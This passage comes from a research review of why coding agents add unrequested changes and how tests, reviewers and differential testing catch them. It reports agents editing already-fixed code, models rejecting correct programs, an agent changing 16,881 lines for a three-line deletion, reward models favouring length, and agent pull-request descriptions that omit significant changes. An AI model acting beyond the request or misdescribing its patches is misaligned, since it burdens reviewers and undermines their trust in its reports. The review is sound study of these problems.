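The four models with public weights changed their own code less in 14 of 16 comparisons, and seven of those differences were statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5, the only model here without public weights, showed no such pattern, and Zhong and colleagues don't know why. Their headline claim that models edit their own code "up to 14% less" appears to refer to the gap between Qwen's 0.24 and 0.38, so it means 14 points on a scale of 100, not 14% fewer characters.

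Some of the unrequested changes were purely stylistic. For instance, Olmo 3 7B renamed a variable from `tmp_dir` to `td` in a function that Qwen had written. When the task was to handle one more type of processor, Olmo 3 7B also invented a type definition, which contained a syntax error and stopped the program from building.

Zhong and colleagues attribute the pattern to style preferences that come from different training data. That is reasonable, but these models also differ in their post-training. Unfamiliar code may also look more like faulty code to a model, which would then rewrite it to improve it. The sets of tasks also differed, because a model could edit its own version of the code only where that version worked. Olmo 3 7B had 79 such tasks and Qwen had 603.

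### Attempted improvement

In many repairs, the extra code is what a programmer would write if asked to make the function more robust. Zhu and colleagues describe the models' default behaviour as closer to "produce a robust solution" than to finding the smallest patch. If this is right, most of the additions should be checks and fallbacks, and a prompt that hints at a fault should produce more of them.

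Defensive checks were the most common kind of change in the heavily over-edited repairs, though GPT-5.5 accounted for much of that. The agents in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* wrote most of their unneeded code as part of the intended fix, and only a small share was left over from debugging. Models make smaller edits when the prompt tells them to preserve the existing code, so they can leave it alone.

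The effect of hinting at a fault is visible in experiments where there was no fault to find. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, gave three models correct solutions to programming exercises and asked whether each solution met its description. One prompt asked only for a yes or no. Another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and, if the answer was no, a corrected version. The table shows how many of the correct HumanEval solutions each model accepted:

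| Model | Yes or no | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.4% | 22.0% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.1% | 56.7% | 53.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.0% | 69.5% | 67.0% |

The longest prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation could not influence the verdict. It later asked for a fix, and that request was enough to make GPT-4o reject most of the correct programs. GPT-4o then needlessly corrected each program it had wrongly rejected.

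The drop was much smaller for the other two models. On another set of exercises, asking for an explanation raised Claude's acceptance rate from 56.9% to 66.1%. GPT-4o accepted 85.4% of the HumanEval solutions when the prompt had it describe what the program should do, describe what the code does, and compare the two. So its acceptance rate for the same correct programs ranged from 11% to 85%, depending on the prompt.

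This test contained no faulty programs, so a model that accepted everything would get a perfect score. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), a larger study, paired each correct program with a buggy one and tested five models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The models still often rejected correct code, and did so more often when the prompt asked for explanations and corrections.

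### Fixing bugs that are already fixed

Coding agents also make unneeded changes when they receive an outdated bug report. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with the developers' fix applied before the agent started. The agents should have left the program code unchanged, although they could still edit tests and documentation. They changed the code in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the model.

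The instructions made a large difference. The table shows how often two of the models correctly left the code alone:

| Instruction | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the codebase to address this report | 36.5% | 56.5% |
| Reproduce the bug first, then fix it | 47.5% | 65.5% |
| The bug report alone | 60.5% | 65.0% |
| Reproduce the bug first, and make no changes if it is gone | 88.5% | 80.5% |

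Reproducing a bug means making it happen again, which is impossible once the bug has been fixed. Two of the instructions told Sonnet to reproduce the bug, and with either one it recognised in roughly 80% of sessions that the bug was gone. But it left the code alone much more often when the instruction also included permission to do so. When Sonnet received only the bug report and changed the code, it had already acknowledged the existing fix in about a quarter of those sessions.

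In 87.1% of the sessions where Sonnet made needless changes, it fixed something other than the reported bug, and in 47.1% it made an edit that had no real effect on behaviour. These percentages are approximate because another model categorised the sessions, and it agreed with a human reader most of the time but not always.

More reasoning did not help much. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at the lowest reasoning setting and 65.8% at the highest, a difference that was not statistically significant. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that the problem is what the agent treats as success rather than too little reasoning.

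A widely repeated increase, from 24% to 77%, comes from an earlier blog post by ETH SRI, the Zurich research group behind the study. These figures are also the rates at which GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone, before and after the prompt allowed for making no changes. The post used a different sample of 235 tasks, many from less popular projects. When the prompt told the model to reproduce the bug first but didn't say it could stop there, the rate was only 30%. Both versions of the experiment found a large effect, but their starting rates of 24% and 60.5% are too far apart for either to be a dependable estimate for other projects.

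Gloaguen and colleagues call the behaviour an "action bias", but one of their results doesn't fit the name very well. In 150 other cases, they applied a weaker model's wrong fix, which left the bug in place. Given only the bug report, GPT-5.4 mini left the code unchanged in 77.3% of these cases, more often than when no change was needed. The comparison is inexact because these tasks were harder, but an agent that was simply biased towards editing should have edited the code here too.

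The researchers blame training, because most practice tasks for coding agents require a change to the code. Agents therefore earn rewards for producing patches and hardly ever for concluding that no patch is necessary. This would explain why permission to do nothing has such a strong effect. However, the researchers inferred this cause from the agents' behaviour and did not test it by training a model differently.

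### Do ratings and rewards favour extra code?

If models learn during post-training to try to improve code in ways nobody asked for, we would expect the rewards to favour longer or more defensive code. There is evidence that rewards can favour longer answers, but most of it is about ordinary text rather than code.

In one common training method, people compare answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that the gains in reward came largely from longer answers. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement, and the paper traced the effect mainly to the reward models. The tasks studied included dialogue and answering questions from web pages.

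Raters may be part of the reason. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), longer answers tend to get higher ratings, and people find complex answers hard to judge. A rater who can't tell whether a 60-line function is correct might take its many input checks as a sign of care. That is a guess. Developers who compared repairs for Zhu and colleagues overwhelmingly found the smaller edits easier to review, but they could see what each repair had changed. A rater who sees only the finished function can't tell that most of it was unnecessary.

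Not all reward models favour longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five on pairs of correct and incorrect answers to school mathematics problems, varying which answer was wordier. An older reward model based on DeBERTa chose the correct answer 83.7% of the time when it was the wordy one and 49.5% when it was the concise one. The other four did better when the correct answer was concise, which suggests that any bias they have is towards brevity. One of them scored 81.2% with concise correct answers and 56.2% with wordy ones.

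Reinforcement learning based on tests could also encourage extra code. Suppose a model adds an input check in 100 attempts. In 3 of them, the check fixes code that would have failed the tests, and in 1 it breaks code that would have passed. If the reward depends only on passing, the check produces a net gain of two passes, and training will strengthen the habit even though the check made no difference in the other 96 attempts. These numbers are invented, and in practice such checks could cause more failures than they prevent.

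GRPO, a popular training method that scores several attempts at the same task against one another, also has a length bias in its original form. It divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, so a long wrong answer loses less per token than a short one. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review, lists this and the length bias in reward models as plausible causes of wordy code, but adds that "neither was studied on code quality directly". It also notes that nobody seems to have measured whether longer reasoning leads to longer code.

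In the closest experiment on coding style, reported in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took copies of OpenAI's o3 model from several stages of its reinforcement learning and trained them to hold opposite beliefs about which coding styles the grader rewards. Defensive coding was one of the three styles. Copies from later stages followed those beliefs more closely. This suggests that a model would write more defensive code if it had learned that graders reward it, but it doesn't show that real graders do.

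### Missing information

Some requests don't contain enough information. The docstring of `parser_flags` gives no order for the flags, so the model has to choose one to answer correctly. If this is the main cause of additions, they should appear mostly where the request leaves out a detail and disappear once that detail is specified.

The student prompts show how much it matters in general to give the model enough information. For 33 of the tasks, experienced programming teachers listed the facts about the function that a successful prompt usually contains, then checked which of them each student's prompts included. Students' last prompts succeeded 86% of the time when they contained all of these facts, compared with 40% when at least one was missing.

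In one task, the function had to compute a shopping bill with sales tax. A student described the calculation correctly, but the code failed because the expected totals had only two decimal places. The student added a sentence about rounding, and the next version passed. By contrast, Lucchetti and colleagues found no reliable improvement when they replaced students' loose terms with standard technical ones.

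The gap between 86% and 40% covers failures of every kind, and the shopping bill is an example of a missing step, not an added one. Students who understood a task better may also have written prompts that were both fuller and clearer. Still, the 40% means that models often fill a gap the way the user wanted, and people notice the unrequested choice only when it is wrong.

Extra information in a prompt can also cause additions. One student asked for the total mass of the planets in a collection and mentioned that their names begin with a capital letter. The model made the capital letter part of its definition of a planet. The prompt succeeded after the student deleted that remark.

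The experiment with outdated bug reports allows a rough comparison between the effects of missing information and the wording of the instructions. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 52.5% of cases without the project's history or a working test environment, in 60.5% with both, and in 70.0% with a test that confirmed the existing fix. Better information made a difference of about 18 percentage points. Switching from instructions that demanded an edit to instructions that allowed none made a difference of 52 points. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two effects were nearly equal, at 23 and 24 points.

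Missing information cannot be the whole explanation. When models repair a single function, they change the order and format of its output even though the existing code already determines both. Models also add very different amounts of code to the same faulty function. They all have the same information, so the difference must come from the models.

### Where the explanations overlap

Codex's sort fits all three explanations. Sorting before joining is probably common in Python code, it makes the output more predictable, and the docstring doesn't mention the order. The explanations can all be true at once, because they explain somewhat different things. Missing information explains why the model had a choice, while imitation and attempted improvement explain why it sorted the flags instead of leaving them as they were.

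Imitation is hard to distinguish from attempted improvement. Published code contains many input checks, so a model can learn to write them in pretraining. Post-training then changes the same next-token probabilities. The finished model has a single probability for each possible next token, and the generated code doesn't show which stage of training made an input check likely.

Changing the prompt doesn't separate the causes either. If telling an agent "Make no changes if the bug is gone" works, the agent may have been trying to improve the code, but it may also have lacked information about what the user wanted, which the instruction supplies. Imitation could explain the result too, because the instruction makes the prompt resemble different training examples.

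Each of the existing studies lacks evidence needed to explain why models add unrequested features. Jesse and colleagues could not inspect the training data. The models that Zhong and colleagues compared differ in both pretraining and post-training. Jin and Chen and, separately, Gloaguen and colleagues varied the prompts but used fully trained models. None of these studies counted how often a sort comes before a join in the training code, or gave the same prompts to one model before and after post-training.

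### An experiment that could separate them

A suitable experiment would vary the training data and the post-training separately:

1. Prepare two collections of code that differ only in how often programs sort a list before joining it, for example in 5% of cases and in 40%. The researchers could add or remove `sorted` in places where the order has no effect on the program.
2. Pretrain one model on each collection.
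3. Give both models the same unfinished functions, each with a docstring. Half of the docstrings state the order of the output and half do not. Have each model complete every function many times and count the added sorts.
4. Give both models the same post-training and repeat the test with the same prompts.

The three explanations predict different results:

| Main cause | Sorting is more common in the training code | After post-training | The docstring states the order |
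|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | More added sorts | Little change | Slightly fewer added sorts |
| Attempted improvement | Little change | More added sorts and checks | Fewer added sorts, but other additions remain |
| Missing information | Little change | Little change | Almost no added sorts |

The experiment would probably find several causes, and it could measure the effect of each. Suppose that, when the docstrings don't mention order, the two models add a sort to 4% and 25% of functions before post-training, and to 15% and 36% afterwards. The difference in training code would then account for 21 percentage points and post-training for 11. If stating the order in the docstring brought all four figures close to zero, the additions would also depend on the docstring leaving the order unspecified.

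The prompts have to be unfinished functions because a model without post-training continues text and doesn't reliably answer requests. Researchers could also try more than one kind of post-training, such as human ratings for one pair of models and tests for another, to learn which reward is responsible. Testing several stages of the same training run, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3, would show when the different sorts of unrequested features become more common.

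Pretraining models for this purpose is expensive, but researchers could run a cheaper test on Olmo 3, whose developers have published its training data and a version of the model from before post-training. They could count how often many familiar patterns, both common and rare, appear in the data, then prompt the earlier version for code and check whether it adds the common ones more often without being asked. They could then run the same prompts on the finished model. This would not prove that frequency in the training data causes the additions, since common patterns may also be more useful.

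## Why do tests and reviewers miss added behaviour, and what finds it?

A test runs code on inputs someone chose and compares the results with what that person expected. It seldom checks that everything else stayed the same, so it misses an added step unless one of those inputs exposes it. A reviewer might notice the step, but many patches get little human attention. Running the old and new code on the same inputs and comparing the results finds far more, although someone still has to decide which differences were intended.

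### What a passing test shows

Take the function from the enrolment example, which should return a list of names without the blank ones. Call it `skip_blank`, and let the model's version also sort the names. Whether a test catches the sort depends entirely on the input:

| Input | Expected result | Result with the added sort | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| `["Adam", "", "Mia"]` | `["Adam", "Mia"]` | `["Adam", "Mia"]` | Passes |
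| `["Zoe", "", "Adam"]` | `["Zoe", "Adam"]` | `["Adam", "Zoe"]` | Fails |

Both tests check that the blank name disappears, which is what the programmer had in mind. People tend to pick inputs like 1, 2, 3 or a, b, c without noticing that they are already in order. A test suite can run every line of the function using only such inputs.

Tests can also reject correct code. If a function must return an article's distinct tags in any order, a test that accepts only `["news", "sport"]` wrongly fails a version that returns `["sport", "news"]`. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes this problem in coding benchmarks. The benchmarks' tests often come from real projects, where developers wrote them to check one particular change rather than to accept every valid solution.

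A common remedy is to sort both lists before comparing them. A test that does this cannot detect an added sort, so whoever writes it has to decide whether the order is part of the contract.

### Patches that pass and still behave differently

SWE-bench Verified decides whether a patch solves a task by running only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran the rest of each project's tests on 877 patches from three early coding agents that had passed this check. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed. One failing patch changed how Django encodes session data in an old format, so the existing function for decoding that format could no longer read the result.

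They then looked for differences that none of the developers' tests would reveal, using a method called PatchDiff:

1. Run the project's tests to find functions that lead to the changed code.
2. Show a language model the agent's patch, the developer's patch and the surrounding code, and ask for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other.
3. Run each test 20 times with each patch, and discard it if the difference is not reliable.

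PatchDiff found a difference in 29.6% of the patches. More than four fifths of those patches had passed all the developers' tests. Wang and colleagues read a sample of 77 to find the causes:

| Cause of the difference | Patches |
|---|---|
| Both patches made the same change in different ways | 36 |
| The agent changed something that the developer left alone | 21 |
| The two patches had no change in common | 16 |
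| The agent left out a change that the developer made | 4 |

Extra changes were about five times as common as omissions. In 13 of the 21 cases with extra changes, the agent handled additional situations, for example by adding a safety check, and in the other 8 it altered the program's existing logic. The *Position* paper by Wang, Yang and colleagues instead found more missing functionality than unrelated changes. But it had language models label all the solved patches, whereas this sample contains only differences that a test exposed.

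Of the 77 patches, 22 were certainly wrong, and extra changes caused 8 of those errors. One agent fixed a Django bug correctly but also repeated a nearby line that adds an item to a list, so the list contained duplicates. Another 4 patches were certainly correct. For the remaining 51, the issue didn't contain enough information to decide. A tool can therefore prove that two patches differ without showing whether anyone wanted the difference.

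Refactoring, or restructuring code without changing what it does, avoids this uncertainty because any change in behaviour is a fault. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) asked six models to simplify or speed up correct Python programs, and to return the original if they could not do so safely. Dristi and Dwyer then ran each original and its new version on 1,000 or 2,000 automatically generated inputs. Depending on the model, 19% to 35% of the new versions gave a different output on at least one input.

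The existing tests missed 202 of these 933 faulty versions, or about 22%. Assuming that every faithful version passed its tests, roughly 7% of the refactorings that passed had changed the program's behaviour. Having more tests didn't obviously help, since the tests missed about the same share of faults in exercises with 21 tests each as in exercises with three. The models include GPT-4o and several older ones, so current models probably break fewer programs, but the faults they still cause may be harder for tests to catch.

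### What human reviewers notice

Maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reject many patches that pass the tests. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three Python projects review 296 patches written by models. METR estimates that the maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the patches that passed the SWE-bench benchmark's tests.

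That estimate accounts for inconsistent reviewing. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divides every approval rate by 0.68, so 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, the models' benchmark scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than their approval rates.

The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: poor code quality (such as wordiness or ignoring the project's conventions), damage to other code, and failure to fix the issue properly. An unrequested addition could lead to any of these, but so could many other faults, so the figure of one half does not measure how often patches contained additions. GPT-5 did much worse on code quality than the Anthropic models in the experiment, which is consistent with the large edits that Zhu and colleagues measured for it. The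 newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human developers normally respond to feedback on their patches, but the agents had no chance to do so.

METR paid its reviewers and offered a bonus for good reviews, but everyday code review is often less thorough. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,596 pull requests (patches offered to a project for review) by coding agents on GitHub. About 61% received no review, and only 16% had a human reviewer.

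In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, a human reviewed about 30% of the agents' requests and 31% of the people's, so the lack of human review shouldn't be blamed on the agents. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix something, compared with fewer than 2% of the comments on people's requests.

Reviewers also seem to be commenting less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counted human comments per thousand lines of code in open-source AI research projects. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the others. Longer patches could explain some of the fall, for instance if agents add many tests that need little discussion.

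A reviewer with little time relies on the written description of the patch. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found a clear mismatch between description and code in only 1.7% of 23,247 pull requests by agents. They read 432 descriptions that were at least partly inaccurate and found that 22% left out significant changes. Their automatic score compares features such as the length of the description and the types of files it mentions, so it would not detect one added sort in an otherwise accurate patch.

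People's patches can also contain changes that nobody mentions. A developer of SciPy, a scientific library for Python, submitted a patch to make the function `differential_entropy` work with more kinds of arrays. The results should have stayed the same, but for one list of 14 numbers the output rose from 2.3588 to 2.5285. The project accepted the patch without anyone noticing this change. *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) found it by running both versions of the function.

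### Running old and new code on the same inputs

This kind of comparison, called differential testing, uses the old code's output as the expected answer, so nobody has to work out the right answers in advance. Every difference may be an unrequested change.

Random inputs easily expose an added sort. Three different names in random order are alphabetical one time in six, so the chance that ten such lists would all already be in order and so fail to reveal the sort is about one in 60 million. Other additions show up only on particular inputs. A step that trims spaces makes no difference to names without spaces at either end, and the harmful guard in RegressionBug-101 matters only when a message breaks off at a certain point.

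Tests therefore work better if they target the changed code. Wang and colleagues compared PatchDiff with two general test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, on 133 patches. PatchDiff found differences in 56 patches and the general tools found none. The comparison overstates PatchDiff's advantage, because technical problems meant that Pynguin produced tests for only 3 patches and CoverUp for only 40. *DiffTestGen* (2026), a later tool that also targets the changed code, exposed differences in 78.2% of pull requests.

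Most of those differences are presumably intended, since people usually change code to change what it does. To separate the unintended ones, Pradel built Testora, which gives a language model each difference along with the pull request's title, description and messages. Of the differences Testora classified as unintended, 58% were, and it found 60% of all the unintended differences. On four Python projects, it identified 30 pull requests with unintended changes, of which 19 introduced a bug and 11 fixed one.

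Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles*, have a model write down which behaviour should change and which should stay the same before it writes any tests. In one of their examples, a change to yt-dlp, a video downloader, added a check for whether a Vimeo link still worked. The check passed the link on in a format that only yt-dlp's Vimeo code understands, so it rejected working links too. The model had listed the ability to download working videos as behaviour to preserve, and a test based on that item passed on the old code and failed on the new code.

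Their tool, ORION, had an F1 score of 0.61 on a benchmark of 154 pull requests, half of which had broken something. F1 combines precision (the share of warnings that are right) and recall (the share of faults found). ORION scored highest of the tools they ran on the full benchmark, but a tool that warned about every pull request would score 0.67, with 50% precision and 100% recall. A trial on 1,459 recently accepted pull requests is better evidence that ORION is useful. It found nine reproducible bugs, and the maintainers have confirmed eight.

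*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes generating tests meant to fail on a faulty change before it enters the codebase. False alarms were the main difficulty here too, and automatic filters reduced the number of failures people had to check by 70%.

### A property test for order

A property test states a rule that must hold for every input, and a tool then searches for an input that breaks it. For `skip_blank`, the rule could be that the remaining names keep their original order. With Hypothesis, a Python library for such tests, it looks like this:

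```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.lists(st.text()))
def test_keeps_order(names):
    remaining = iter(list(names))
    assert all(name in remaining for name in skip_blank(names))
```

Hypothesis generates many lists of text and calls the test with each one. The third line from the bottom names the input, and the next line copies it in case the function rearranges the caller's list. The last line searches the copy for each returned name, starting each search where the previous one stopped. If the input is Zoe, Adam and the function returns Adam, Zoe, the search for Adam passes over Zoe, so the search for Zoe reaches the end of the list without finding a match and the test fails.

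Unlike a comparison of old and new code, this test does not flag intended changes. If the old function kept blank names and the new one removes them, the two versions differ on every list that contains a blank, and an added sort could go unnoticed among those differences. The property test still passes when blanks are removed and fails only when the order changes.

This rule checks only the order of the names. A function that always returned an empty list would pass, and so would one that removed duplicate names. A second rule, that the result must have as many names as the input has non-blank names, would catch both. But someone has to think of each rule, and a programmer who has thought about order could also have specified it in the request.

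### Removing unneeded changes after the agent finishes

Goel and colleagues measured unneeded code in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* by undoing the blocks of a patch one by one. The same method can also remove that code. It comes from delta debugging, a technique for cutting a failing input down to the part that causes the failure. Ordinary work has no benchmark tests for checking whether a block is needed, so the researchers also tried clean-up methods that an agent could use in practice.

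One method shows the finished patch to the model (or a close relative of it) and asks it to justify each change and drop any it can't justify. The other undoes one block of code at a time and leaves it out if the agent's own tests and the repository's existing tests still pass. The researchers scored the results with their stricter check, which also counts a block as needed if the developer's patch has the same behaviour.

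| | Model justifies each change | Undoing changes while tests pass |
|---|---|---|
| Patches examined | 6,345 | 2,495 |
| Code blocks removed | 1,238 | 863 |
| Precision: removed blocks that were unneeded | 65.7% | 46.3% |
| Recall: unneeded blocks that it removed | 35.5% | 67.3% |
| Patches that still solve the task | 98.2% | 89.1% |

Undoing changes finds nearly twice as large a share of the unneeded code, but more than half of what it removes was needed, because it treats any untested code as unneeded. If an issue asks for a clear error message and no test triggers the error, it removes the code for that message. The model can use the issue to identify the message as required, but it also tends to keep its own additions. It dropped 40.5% of the untested blocks that made the patch behave differently from the developer's and 14.7% of those that made it behave the same, so it can distinguish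 them to some extent.

The 89.1% figure overstates how safe undoing is. The procedure never removes a patch's last remaining block of code, so it cannot alter the 1,468 patches that have only one. All the failures must therefore be among the other 1,027 patches, so undoing changes broke about a quarter of the patches it could have altered. That is too many for automatic deletion, although Goel and colleagues recommend building this kind of clean-up into the harness. Marking the blocks for a reviewer would be safer.

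The method also needs tests it can rerun. It could be used on only 2,495 of 6,724 patches, mostly because the agent had left no separate test command. When the method used only the repository's tests, precision on the same patches fell to 22.0%, because those tests don't check the new fix.

Combining the methods is of limited help. Where both were available, removing only the blocks that both selected gave a precision of 67.7% and a recall of 27.1%. Stopping the agent when its own tests first pass achieves almost nothing, because it has already written most of the unneeded code by then.

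An agent's own tests can even keep unrequested code in place. If an agent adds a sort and then writes a test that expects sorted output, removing the sort makes that test fail, so the sort stays. In a simulation on all the patches, the agents' tests kept 22.7% of the unneeded blocks this way.

Those tests are much weaker at finding bugs inside the additions. Goel and colleagues put 1,962 small artificial bugs into the agents' code, for example by changing a constant or deleting a statement. The tests that the agents had added caught 73.2% of the bugs in needed code but only 31.2% of those in unneeded code. The benchmark's tests caught 83.4% and 31.2%. The benchmark's figure for unneeded code is low partly because a block counts as unneeded only if the benchmark's tests pass without it. The agents' tests weren't used to decide which blocks were unneeded, so their result is better evidence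 that additions get less testing than the rest of a patch.

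## When is an unrequested addition the right choice?

An unrequested addition is the right choice when almost anyone making the request would want it, or when it affects no other code and is easy to remove. If an addition changes existing behaviour and the model can't tell whether a caller relies on the old behaviour, it is usually better to ask first, if someone is there to answer.

### What requests leave out

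Suppose a programmer asks for a function that shows visitors' comments on a web page. The simplest version puts the text straight into the page. If a comment contains a script, every reader's browser will run it, which could let an attacker take over their accounts. The usual protection is to escape the text by replacing characters such as `<` with codes that a browser displays but doesn't execute. Programmers rarely ask for escaping, and a test with an ordinary comment passes without it. They rarely ask for files to be closed either, and a program that leaves them open works in a short test but may fail after a week, when it reaches the operating system's limit on open files.

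A request for a working comment page implies these steps, so they are not strictly unrequested. But the model has to infer them, and a model that never went beyond the wording of the request would omit both.

People leave such steps out even when they know about them. The engineers interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) could name common security flaws but put no security requirements in their first prompts. They expected to catch problems in review. When an agent builds a whole web application, there may be no such review. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) points out that the agent's default choices then determine how secure the application is.

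Current models add too few security protections unasked. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) gave four models 450 tasks with and without a one-sentence reminder to write secure code. For three of the four, the reminder raised the share of solutions that were both working and secure by 15 to 21 percentage points. Most solutions were still insecure, but the models could clearly have added some of the missing protection without being reminded. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) found that agents often recognised a risk and then left it in the code.

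Requests also leave out details unrelated to security. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong et al., 2026) compared 163 real bug reports and feature requests with what the developers eventually built. On average, a request left out 4.5 points that the solution needed. For most combinations of agent and model, missing such a point was the most common cause of failure. GPT-5.4 listed the missing points partly from the developers' patches, and two of the researchers checked every list, but some points may still be the developers' own choices rather than requirements.

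An agent that does only what was requested can also leave a bug in shared code. Suppose a function numbers the months from 0 to 11 instead of 1 to 12, and three pages use it. A user reports that the invoice page shows the wrong month, and an agent adds 1 on that page. The other two pages are still wrong. If somebody later fixes the function, the invoice page will still add 1 and show January as February.

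Developers themselves often go beyond the literal request, and many of the untested additions in agents' patches behave just like the developer's own patch.

### When silence is deliberate

One of the requests that Zhou and colleagues collected shows the opposite danger. OpenRefine, a program for cleaning data, removed spaces from the ends of values when it imported TSV files (tables with tabs between the columns), even when the user had turned this off. The same part of the program imports CSV files (tables with commas between the columns). The fix had to leave CSV imports unchanged, but this limit was missing from the request, and making both formats behave alike would have seemed a sensible improvement.

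People who have worked on a project for years know many such limits and seldom write them down. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam et al., 2026), a survey of 239 people with code review experience, quotes one reviewer as saying, "AI does not have tacit knowledge, a human does."

Developers may also leave out error handling deliberately. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a real project in which an agent only had to increase a timeout in an unreliable test but also added defensive code. A developer objected that "defensive coding is not required in test code". A test is supposed to fail when something goes wrong, and code that handles the error may hide the failure.

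Even escaping can be a mistake if another part of the program already does it. Escaping "Fish & chips" once produces `Fish &amp; chips`, which a browser displays correctly. Escaping it twice produces `Fish &amp;amp; chips`, which the browser displays as `Fish &amp; chips`.

Someone also has to review and maintain every addition. In another of Tian and colleagues' examples, an agent asked to delete three lines of unused code changed 16,881 lines in 89 files. Most cases are much milder, but reviewers are already under pressure. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 77.8% reported more pull requests needing review. Of the 200 who described in detail how their habits had changed, 45% mentioned ways to limit the load, such as asking for smaller patches or refusing to start a review. The maintainers in METR's experiment rejected some working patches partly for wordiness.

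Additions are therefore easiest to justify when they are precautions that no sensible person would refuse, and hardest to justify where the program could reasonably behave in more than one way. A model that escapes comments but does not reorder a list would satisfy both sides.

### Do reviewers want added tests?

Reviewers want evidence that a patch works, and a good test provides it. When Rahman and colleagues asked how communication changes with AI-written pull requests, 60% of the 195 substantive answers mentioned asking for tests, logs, manual checks or similar evidence. But reviewers don't necessarily trust tests that agents write, and one complained of tests that only confirm something true by definition.

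Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, found that existing tests miss much of the code agents change, and that the tests agents add often don't cover more of it. In accepted pull requests, the projects' existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines that agents had changed in Java and 27.0% in Python. When agents also changed tests, coverage of their own code increased in 35.9% of the Java pull requests and 22.5% of the Python ones. Some of the Java pull requests showed no increase because the code was already fully covered. In Python, most of those with no increase did add new tests, but the tests didn't run any more of the changed lines. Such tests may be useful for something else, but they are poor evidence that the patch works.

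Including tests doesn't seem to make acceptance much more likely. Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, compared pull requests with and without tests from five agents. Acceptance rates were similar for four of the agents, but Devin's was 44.1% with tests and 60.6% without. The pull requests with tests were also much larger (for GitHub Copilot, a median of 323 changed lines, compared with 49 without tests), so the comparison partly reflects bigger and harder tasks. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that the odds of acceptance were roughly half as high when tests were included, but its comparison has the same problem.

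### A local change, a shared change or a question

A small benchmark tested whether coding agents can tell how far a change should reach. The task was to support "expedite" requests in a program with two queues, one for returns and one for the warehouse. Both queues use the same function to interpret priorities. An agent could change only the returns queue, change the shared function, or ask which change the user wanted.

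The task had three versions. In one, the request and the project's written policy limited the feature to returns. In another, they extended it to the whole platform. The third did not specify the scope, and under the benchmark's rule, the agent should ask one question and stop.

| What the request and policy specified | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Returns only, or the whole platform | 18 | All 18 made the right change |
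| Neither | 9 | 5 asked, 2 changed only returns, 2 changed the shared function |

All four runs that guessed passed every test. The tests could only check that existing behaviour still worked, because nobody had decided what the new behaviour should be.

The benchmark's developer initially thought that narrower patches are safer. An outside reviewer then read 18 earlier attempts without knowing which models had written them, and said some local changes did too little. If a rule belongs to every queue, adding it to only one creates a special case that somebody must later find and remove. This is a sound objection to treating the smallest patch as the best one, but it rests on a reviewer's judgment, not a measured difference in harm.

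Nine runs on one invented task can't establish how often agents ask. Every prompt also included an instruction to use a question tool if the request was seriously ambiguous, which probably made questions more common than in ordinary use. Agents asked in one of three runs in two of the set-ups and in all three runs in the third, but the set-ups differed in both model and harness, so the benchmark can't show which mattered.

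Asking questions can help a lot on larger jobs. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from real freelance projects that each paid at least 4,000 dollars. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6 of them from the client's initial request, 49 after questioning a simulated client, and 75 with the full requirements from the start. Some of that gain comes from learning the exact inputs and outputs the tests expected. The simulated client was always available, whereas a real one may take a day to reply. For a two-line fix, waiting that long could be worse than guessing wrong.

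### Refactorings mixed into fixes

Agents sometimes restructure code while fixing something else, and so do human developers. Tian and colleagues examined 3,691 patches that agents had written for 128 Java issues, none of which was mainly about refactoring. A detection tool found at least one refactoring in 21% of the agents' patches and 37% of the developers' patches. The agents used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

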